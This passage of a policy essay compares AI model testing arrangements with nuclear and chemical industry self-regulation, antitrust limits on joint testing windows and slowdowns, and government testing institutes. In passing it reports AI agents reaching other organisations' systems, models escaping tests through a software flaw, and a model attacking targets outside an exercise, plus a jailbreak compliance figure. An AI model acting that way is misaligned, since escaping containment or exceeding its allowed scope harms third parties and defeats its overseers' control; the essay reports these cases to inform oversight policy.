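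The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside testing as a complement to in-house work, not a replacement for it. The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a danger threshold, when a developer is relying on a new kind of safeguard, or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge. In these cases, an assessor might repeat the tests whose results fell closest to the threshold, check whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon, or try to defeat the safeguards with its own methods. The Forum thinks a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any threshold.

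Outside evaluators are scarce, so it helps to reserve them for the models that seem most dangerous, but the developer's own tests usually determine which models those are. A developer that invites outsiders only after a worrying in-house result will never ask them to examine the dangerous models its own tests missed, where a second opinion would do the most good. Outside tests of a few randomly chosen models that seem harmless would show how often in-house tests miss a dangerous one.

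The Forum presents its report as an account of members' practices, not a set of standards, and leaves the timing and depth of outside assessment to each developer. The Forum is a useful place to exchange methods, but as a shared testing body it lacks inspectors, common tests and any penalty for a member that does badly.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the crew in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979, American power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to spread such lessons and inspect every plant.

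A team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other companies' plants visits each plant about every two years. The team watches the crews at work, interviews them and compares what it sees with standards that go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. For many years its president presented the ratings at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face the result in front of his peers.

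A bad rating also costs money, because the companies jointly own an insurer that requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The public doesn't see the ratings or the inspection reports. INPO's supporters argue that staff speak more openly when they know their words won't be made public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can read the reports, but in 1992 a campaign group lost a long court case to make the NRC release INPO documents.

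Embarrassment did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the NRC closed it in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then warned the owner's board that its managers were still not dealing with the problem, and the company's leaders left. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, add that INPO has twice chosen to pass its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A plant manager who ignores INPO therefore risks a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

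King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns did become much rarer after INPO was founded. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies learned from experience, so nobody knows how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### The chemical industry and Responsible Care

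The chemical industry had a similar shock and responded with a much weaker programme. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In polls, most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme, called Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

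Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no results for companies to achieve. For example, the code on pollution required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required. At the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the rules.

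King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must send to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then used each facility's size and line of business to estimate its expected emissions, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

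Members polluted more than comparable companies and were more common in the more polluting parts of the industry. Economists call this adverse selection, where the companies with the most to hide gain the most from a respectable label. Large companies and well-known ones also joined more often, presumably because they had more reputation to lose.

Membership did not seem to make companies cleaner. In King and Lenox's simpler comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that stricter method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study therefore found no benefit from membership, but it does not establish that membership did harm.

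The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study measured routine pollution, whereas the programme was a response to a catastrophic accident, and such accidents are too rare to show up in these data.

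The association later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to the research by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. Those changes came more than a decade after the launch, and until then a company could advertise its membership without letting an outsider check its work.

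### Why one programme had force and the other did not

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between members | Little | Strong | Very strong |
| Who checks | Institute staff and visiting peers | The company itself | The developer and evaluators it admits |
| Penalty for poor results | Embarrassment, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Gentle pressure | No agreed penalty |
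| Regulator behind the programme | Yes | No | Not in the United States |

This table leaves out shared fate because it was common to both programmes. Nuclear companies knew that another meltdown could close every plant, and chemical companies knew that another Bhopal would damage them all. Such fear helps explain why an industry starts a programme. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

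Fear of a disaster isn't enough to make each member test carefully. Suppose that a disaster at any of five companies would cost each of the five 200, and that careful testing costs a company 20 and makes a disaster there five percentage points less likely. The testing saves the industry 50 on average (5% of 1,000), but it saves the company that pays for it only 10, which is less than the testing costs. If the others were certain to catch a company that skipped the tests, a penalty of more than 10 would make testing the less expensive choice. If they caught it half the time, the penalty would have to be more than 20.

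The penalty therefore depends on reliable inspections and someone willing to impose it. Responsible Care had neither in its first decade. INPO had inspections, and its members knew the NRC could act when persuasion failed. King and Lenox also point out that INPO had fewer members and that regulation limited competition among them. They conclude that a programme may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to tell when a company is falling short.

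The chemical companies' fears also differed from the nuclear companies' because pollution hurt the chemical industry mainly through its reputation, which an association can improve by advertising as well as by cleaning up. A frontier AI programme would also be tempted to advertise instead of reducing risks if developers worried more about how the public sees AI than about what their models might do.

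### How well AI developers fit the nuclear example

There are few frontier developers, so it is easier for them to agree and to notice when one of them cheats. One developer's problems can also affect the others. The White House document of September 2026 asked all six signatories to accept outside evaluators, although only some of them had let agents reach other organisations' systems. But California sued only OpenAI. An accident at one developer may also send its customers to another, whereas a power company in Ohio could not take over a neighbouring company's customers when that company had a bad inspection.

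This rivalry makes INPO's method of inspection hard to copy. An engineer visiting another company's reactor could take home useful ideas without hurting the host's business, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn what McCandlish wanted to keep from competitors. A shared body for AI would need its own permanent staff, with limits on what they could pass to any member. Competition law would also restrict what the members could discuss or punish together.

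Sharing news of failures would be easier. After Three Mile Island, INPO collected reports of minor faults so that other plants could look for the same problem. AI developers have done this informally, as when Anthropic searched its own test records after the Hugging Face break-in. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. A shared body could send each finding to every member within days without revealing how the model was built.

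The lack of a regulator is the largest difference. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, NDTV reports, so an American developer that ignored a shared body's findings would face little risk of federal punishment. European rules and state courts provide some pressure, but neither works like an agency that can close a plant soon after reading an inspection report. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes need clear and impartial evaluation, and rely on the threat of government regulation or on pressure from campaign groups to discipline their members.

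INPO's secrecy would therefore be a poor model for an AI testing body. Secrecy does limited harm in the nuclear industry because the NRC can see the information withheld from the public. If an AI body kept its ratings secret and no regulator read them, a developer could accept a bad rating, change nothing and still advertise its membership. Until such a regulator exists, the body would have to publish enough for customers, insurers and journalists to react. It could keep technical details confidential while publishing each developer's name and rating, and the questions that developer had refused to answer.

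A shared body would also have to deal with developers that don't join. American companies that run reactors all belong to INPO, since they can hardly operate without insurance and a licence. Nothing comparable makes AI developers join, and METR's exercise covered only four companies, none of them xAI or a Chinese developer. Nash notes that companies can get many of the benefits of a trade association's work without joining. In AI, a developer outside the scheme might gain more than its members. If members agreed to give evaluators 20 business days before each release, an outsider that finished a model on the same day as a member could launch it four weeks earlier. Members would then have a reason to shorten the period or leave.

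The body could test models from non-member developers without the developers' permission, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and publish the results in the same form as its members' ratings. Customers could then compare members' and non-members' models, and a developer with a good model might join so that evaluators could see it at its best. But this testing can start only once the model is public, and if the developer has released the weights, nobody can recall the copies people already have.

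## Antitrust limits on joint testing

If rival developers agree to give evaluators 20 business days with each model before release, they also agree not to release any model until that period ends. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold products back, so the agreement can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. Each developer may still decide on its own to test for as long as it likes.

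### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, has banned agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and bare promises to produce less, as illegal *per se*, without studying their effects. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which compares an agreement's harms and benefits to competition.

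Suppose a customer sues developers for agreeing to a 20-day testing window. The customer first shows that the agreement harmed competition, for example by delaying better models. The developers then show a benefit, perhaps that the window allows the proper testing buyers need to judge a model. The customer can still win by showing that a milder measure, such as publishing how many days each evaluator had, would have worked as well.

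The developers' best reason for agreeing to test is that it protects outsiders from accidents, but this may not help them in court because such protection is not in itself a benefit to competition. In the example of the two labs, the agreement was worth 8 to the labs and 160 to outsiders.

In Europe, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. EU guidelines from 2023 also let them count some benefits to society, provided that the people who benefit overlap substantially with the buyers in the affected market. Preventing a pandemic would probably qualify, since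 it would protect nearly every buyer, but protecting a few people outside the market from AI-generated intimate images might not.

The penalties are large enough to worry any developer. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, a customer who loses $10 million through an illegal agreement can recover $30 million, and can collect all of it from any one of the companies involved.

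### Engineers, boilers and car exhausts

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued under the Sherman Act, the Society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that no defendant could use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself was harmful. The Court added that an exception for dangerous products would cover so many goods that it would amount to repealing the Act.

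This ruling makes it harder for developers to justify a joint delay by arguing that competition makes them careless, as it does in the race models. But the Court accepted that a profession's ethical rules may sometimes help competition. Developers could therefore defend a common test as a source of reliable information for buyers, as long as they didn't use it as an excuse to stop competing.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety code for boilers that most American states had written into law. Hydrolevel, a small company, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a time delay, when the water ran low. The company had just won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller sat on the Society's committee for heating boilers. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to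 the Society about time delays, and the chairman then prepared the Society's answer, which suggested that devices with them were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the answer to customers.

The Supreme Court held the Society liable, although it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The committee members had used the authority of its name, and the Society was in the best position to prevent that. A shared testing body for AI would run the same risk if, for example, an OpenAI employee on its committee interpreted a rule so that a rival's open-weight model seemed to fail. The judgment gives such a body a strong reason to keep industry experts away from decisions about their competitors and to have somebody independent review every interpretation, but it doesn't forbid industry safety codes or the use of industry experts.

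In 1955 the large American car makers agreed to cooperate on pollution controls by sharing patents on the equipment without charging royalties. The Justice Department sued them and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had also agreed to install the equipment only on dates they all accepted. According to the complaint, they told California in 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the car makers concluded that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

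The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls. AI developers who jointly told evaluators or lawmakers that a safeguard was not yet feasible would invite the same suspicion, especially if one of them already had a working version.

The European Commission reached a full decision in a similar case in 2021. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. The Commission found that the companies had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and that they had assured one another they would not compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler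 paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

The Commission also said the companies could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop software for dosing it. For AI, the equivalent would be agreeing on file formats and test software while leaving each developer free to build stronger safeguards. It also matters whether an agreement sets a minimum or a fixed amount. If every developer promises evaluators at least 20 days, one can still attract customers by offering 40, but if they all promise exactly 20, they have agreed not to compete on safety, much as the German companies did on emissions.

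### Which testing agreements are riskiest

Developers already share test methods and take part in joint exercises. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that this cooperation depends on an untested legal assumption, and that rivals cooperate on safety in the same areas in which they compete. The likely order of risk, from lowest to highest, is:

| Agreement | Risk | Main legal danger | Safer version |
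|---|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Low | Results may reveal a rival's plans | Share the test without unreleased results |
| Use one evaluator | Low to moderate | Developers may shut out other evaluators or hold down fees | Each developer chooses separately |
| Set a minimum testing window | Moderate to high | Every model comes out later | An evaluator certifies longer tests, and developers may decline |
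| Release nothing until it passes a test | High | Rivals can keep a product off the market | An independent body publishes the result, and each developer decides |
| Keep to a common pace | Very high | Developers agree to improve their products more slowly | Each developer sets its own pace, or a law sets one |

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* supports both ends of this ranking. It compares sharing information about model flaws, misuse and defences to sharing information about cyberattacks, which American authorities have long accepted. Discussions of capabilities, release dates, investment and the pace of innovation are closer to decisions that rivals must make separately.

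A single evaluator working for all developers would learn their launch dates. If it told OpenAI when Anthropic planned to release a model, it could help them coordinate without meeting. Pooled funding also raises a problem if developers jointly set evaluators' fees, because they would be buyers agreeing on a price. An independent fund that sets the fees itself would be safer than a committee of developers.

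An evaluator can also demand 20 days in each of its contracts, because it makes that decision alone. The legal risk rises if it asks each developer to accept on condition that the others do, since a court could then infer an agreement among the developers. A voluntary certificate avoids most of this risk but protects less, because a developer in a hurry could release its model without one.

An agreement to release only models that pass a test would restrict members more than a fixed delay would, since a model that failed might never be released. But the test would be more closely tied to safety than the delay, and a court applying the rule of reason might count that in the developers' favor. The outcome would depend largely on who wrote the test and whether members could release a model that failed it. Members that also persuaded cloud companies to refuse untested models from developers outside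 the agreement would face much greater legal risk, because they would be using the test to exclude competitors.

An agreement to develop AI at a common pace is the hardest kind to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as a restriction on output. If they decided that restricting output was its only purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful. The law firm contrasts this with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, makes a similar point in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He thinks the developers have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated later releases as a consequence.

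Careful wording offers limited protection, since a court will also look at what the companies do. Even a public offer can create legal risk. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as saying that it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, has treated some public invitations to rivals as unlawful without alleging that any rival accepted.

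### Protections for joint work

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research in the United States. It requires courts to judge this research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the authorities within 90 days of forming the venture. The customer who lost $10 million could then recover about $10 million instead of $30 million. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so a laboratory that several developers ran together to design safety tests would probably qualify. It does not cover a promise to limit the partners' other research, except where that is necessary to protect secrets, so an agreement to keep a common pace would fall outside it.

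In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that develop standards, including when they check whether products comply. The protection does not cover the companies that take part. In a case like Hydrolevel's, it could reduce the damages owed by a shared testing body, but not those owed by a developer that had misused the body's rules.

Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. This process would suit a plan for a common evaluator, because the developers can describe it in detail. But the letter doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, and the department can later change its position. Mondaq notes that agency guidance may persuade a court but cannot create an exemption from antitrust law.

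A 2014 policy statement describes how companies may exchange technical information about cyberattacks. Congress went further the next year by passing a law that exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. The exemption would help developers warn one another about a software flaw that agents had used to escape a test, but it does not cover release dates. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Congress had extended the law only to December 11, 2026, and 35 business associations were asking for an extension to 2035.

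The FTC and the US Justice Department withdrew their more general guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026, AI Central reports, but had not issued one by July.

The EU's guidelines are more helpful for common tests. A standard normally raises no competition concern if anyone can help set it, the process is transparent, all companies can use it on fair terms and none has to follow it. A shared method for measuring refusals could meet these conditions, but a binding promise not to release a model that failed would not. EU rules also exempt some joint research by competitors with a combined market share of no more than 25%, but the leading developers could easily exceed that limit.

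Government encouragement does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by saying that officials had known about it and tacitly approved it. The White House accord of September 2026 therefore gives its six signatories no immunity if they agree on testing windows among themselves. Companies can, however, follow a public rule, such as a law requiring 20 days of testing, without making any agreement with their rivals.

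### Requests for an exemption in 2026

In July 2026 AI researchers signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace frontier AI development, which they said the world did not yet have (Fortune, 2026). That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among frontier companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. In the second step, the companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".

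Holland & Knight suggests this could take the form of checkpoints. A model that could break into software at a certain rate, for example, would have to meet agreed alignment standards before its developer released it or trained it further. Developers might also limit computing power, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. All of these measures go well beyond a testing window.

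Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. According to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express), he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But a waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

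FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as his personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. As of mid-September, none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

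Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Senate had not begun floor debate on that bill by early November, according to MeriTalk. If the exemption became law, it would let developers warn one another about a dangerous test result but not agree on how long to test.

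On November 17 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law was enough for developers that agreed to slow down. Two weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that legislation include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Rivals may lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint requests to the government from antitrust claims.

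Anthropic also acted alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while proposing that the law require 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Anthropic may see 14 days as a start, but one would expect the same gap from a company worried about falling behind.

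### Whether the fear is justified

Some former antitrust enforcers think developers exaggerate the legal risk. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told The Verge that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, also thinks existing law is sufficient. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

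They are probably right about sharing tests and warnings, but Lehane's remark concerned safety talks rather than a joint slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further, according to Clubic. He argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and competition, and that the law allows restrictions necessary for useful cooperation. This could answer the objection from the 1978 engineers' case, since a disaster that shut down the industry would leave buyers with fewer products. But the developers would need evidence that their agreement would prevent such a disaster and that separate decisions or a milder agreement would not.

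Lawfare argues that fear of prosecution discourages cooperation even where the law allows it. A company's lawyers may see a small chance of a huge claim and no direct profit from sharing a test. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models, so the fear has not stopped all cooperation, but nobody can count the joint tests that lawyers discouraged. A business review letter for one well-defined testing plan would help, and would reduce competition less than a general exemption.

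Others think the restrictions are useful. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the car cases show that the worry is reasonable. In those cases, engineers met to discuss real technical problems, and authorities later accused their employers of agreeing to do less about pollution. Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, warns that developers who agreed not to adopt a safety measure could face a similar charge.

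Developers could likewise agree on a test that all their models pass easily and promise not to publish anything more demanding. Customers and outsiders would be worse off, and no developer would have to compete with a more careful rival. Antitrust law can stop that agreement, but it can't require anyone to test. If the two labs in the earlier example both skipped their tests without speaking to each other, neither would break the Sherman Act.

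## Government testing institutes

A government can pay for testing out of taxes, so its evaluators don't need fees from developers and their budget doesn't depend on whether a model does well. No other arrangement separates testing from company revenue so completely. A government can also make every developer follow the same rule without breaking antitrust law. But most public testers in 2026 can examine an unreleased model only with the developer's consent, and governments have their own reasons to want models released quickly.

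### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the science and technology ministry, is the best-funded public tester. It lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their models, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. It publishes some of its findings, for example that leading open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, but it shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies.

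In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach works for an AI tool that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can inspect, but not for an unreleased model that escapes from a test, because nobody is yet using it in a regulated industry.

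The US testing institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article in La Nación, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. No statute protects it, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

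The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission and is the only one of the three with a legal right of access. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can first demand documents. If these don't settle whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

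| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in 2026 | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team with no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, many on work other than safety |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | The AI Act |
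| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the Commission demands it |
| Power over releases | None | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Publication | Some research and test results | Stopped in 2026 | Rules and guidance, with confidentiality for company information |

Even in Europe, a developer does not need approval before it launches a model. The possibility of a recall gives developers a reason to test properly first, but a recall can't undo harm done in the first weeks after launch. The AI Office also depends on contractors for much of its technical testing. Since the Commission pays them, they are better insulated from commercial pressure than evaluators that developers hire, although some also work for developers.

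### Voluntary agreements and the White House review

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's plan for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The announcement did not mention Meta. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft made a similar agreement with UK AISI.

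Under the American agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI has deeper access than many private evaluators, but like them, it can lose that access if a developer dislikes the results.

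A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that the White House might order a government review of new models before release. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objected that company executives would help design the review and that a bad result would not necessarily block a release. She also noted that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd description for an independent examiner.

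The order President Trump signed on June 2 covers only hacking ability, and companies take part voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure. Security agencies write a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Developers are then asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to a first group of "trusted partners".

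Thirty days is roughly the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary, but here it is a maximum. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the text, the measures or the starting date. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the test and criminals from learning from it. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is strict, and the NSA has nobody to catch its mistakes.

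The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. This would give the NSA a competent second opinion, but it would not help with a developer that declines to take part.

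### When the state is in a race too

A government that takes no money from a developer may still want that developer to beat a foreign one. In the example of the two labs, testing prevented an expected 84 of damage, and a lab that tested while its rival released lost 50 to that rival. If both labs are in one country, the 50 only moves between domestic companies, and the government should insist on the test. If the rival is abroad, the country loses the 50, but testing is still worthwhile if all the possible victims live at home. If half of the outsiders who might be hurt live abroad and the government ignores them, the test prevents only 44 of the damage the government counts (8% of 550). That is less than the 50 lost, so the government would skip the test.

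There is some evidence of this problem in American policy. According to CAISI's announcement, one purpose of its agreements is to understand "the state of international AI competition." Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force's task is to coordinate federal work so that America stays ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An official with that task may see a month of testing mainly as time for China to catch up.

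National rivalry can also affect which results a tester publishes. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The figures may be accurate, but a tester that publishes its worst findings about foreign models and keeps those about domestic models private can still mislead readers.

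Rivalry between countries sometimes encourages more testing. A government that fears foreign hackers wants to know how a model could help them, which helps explain why the White House chose hacking for its first framework. Testing by another country can also reduce the conflict of interest. Britain mostly tests American models, so a harsh finding harms its own industry less. But it still wants American companies to invest in Britain and sell to its public services, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

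### Promoting, buying and testing at once

The ministry that runs UK AISI is also responsible for helping the British AI industry grow. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the change would build public confidence and drive the use of AI across the economy, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. At the same time, it announced that it would explore using Anthropic's models in public services. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the government's October 2026 budget gave £120 million to the institute and £140 million to a programme for British AI companies and technology.

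The same budget set up a biosecurity programme that will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The maximum is three times UK AISI's regular annual funding. The credits don't go to the institute, and there is no evidence that they have influenced its testing. But a minister who wants them renewed has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with either company.

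The United States once had the same problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A similar split for AI would put the testers outside the ministry responsible for growth. They would still depend on politicians for money, but their minister would no longer have to win investment from the companies they test.

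A government that buys AI may want weaker safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A judge called the move "Orwellian". In May, another part of the government announced that it had renegotiated its agreement to test Anthropic's models for danger. A company in that position might reasonably wonder whether what it shows the testers could affect its dispute with the military.

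Ministers can also change what a testing institute focuses on without interfering with its results. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, said the new name, with "Security" in place of "Safety", reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the turn towards defence. The British change was fairly mild, since UK AISI still studies models that act on their own, as in the Astra tests in which the model attacked targets outside the exercise.

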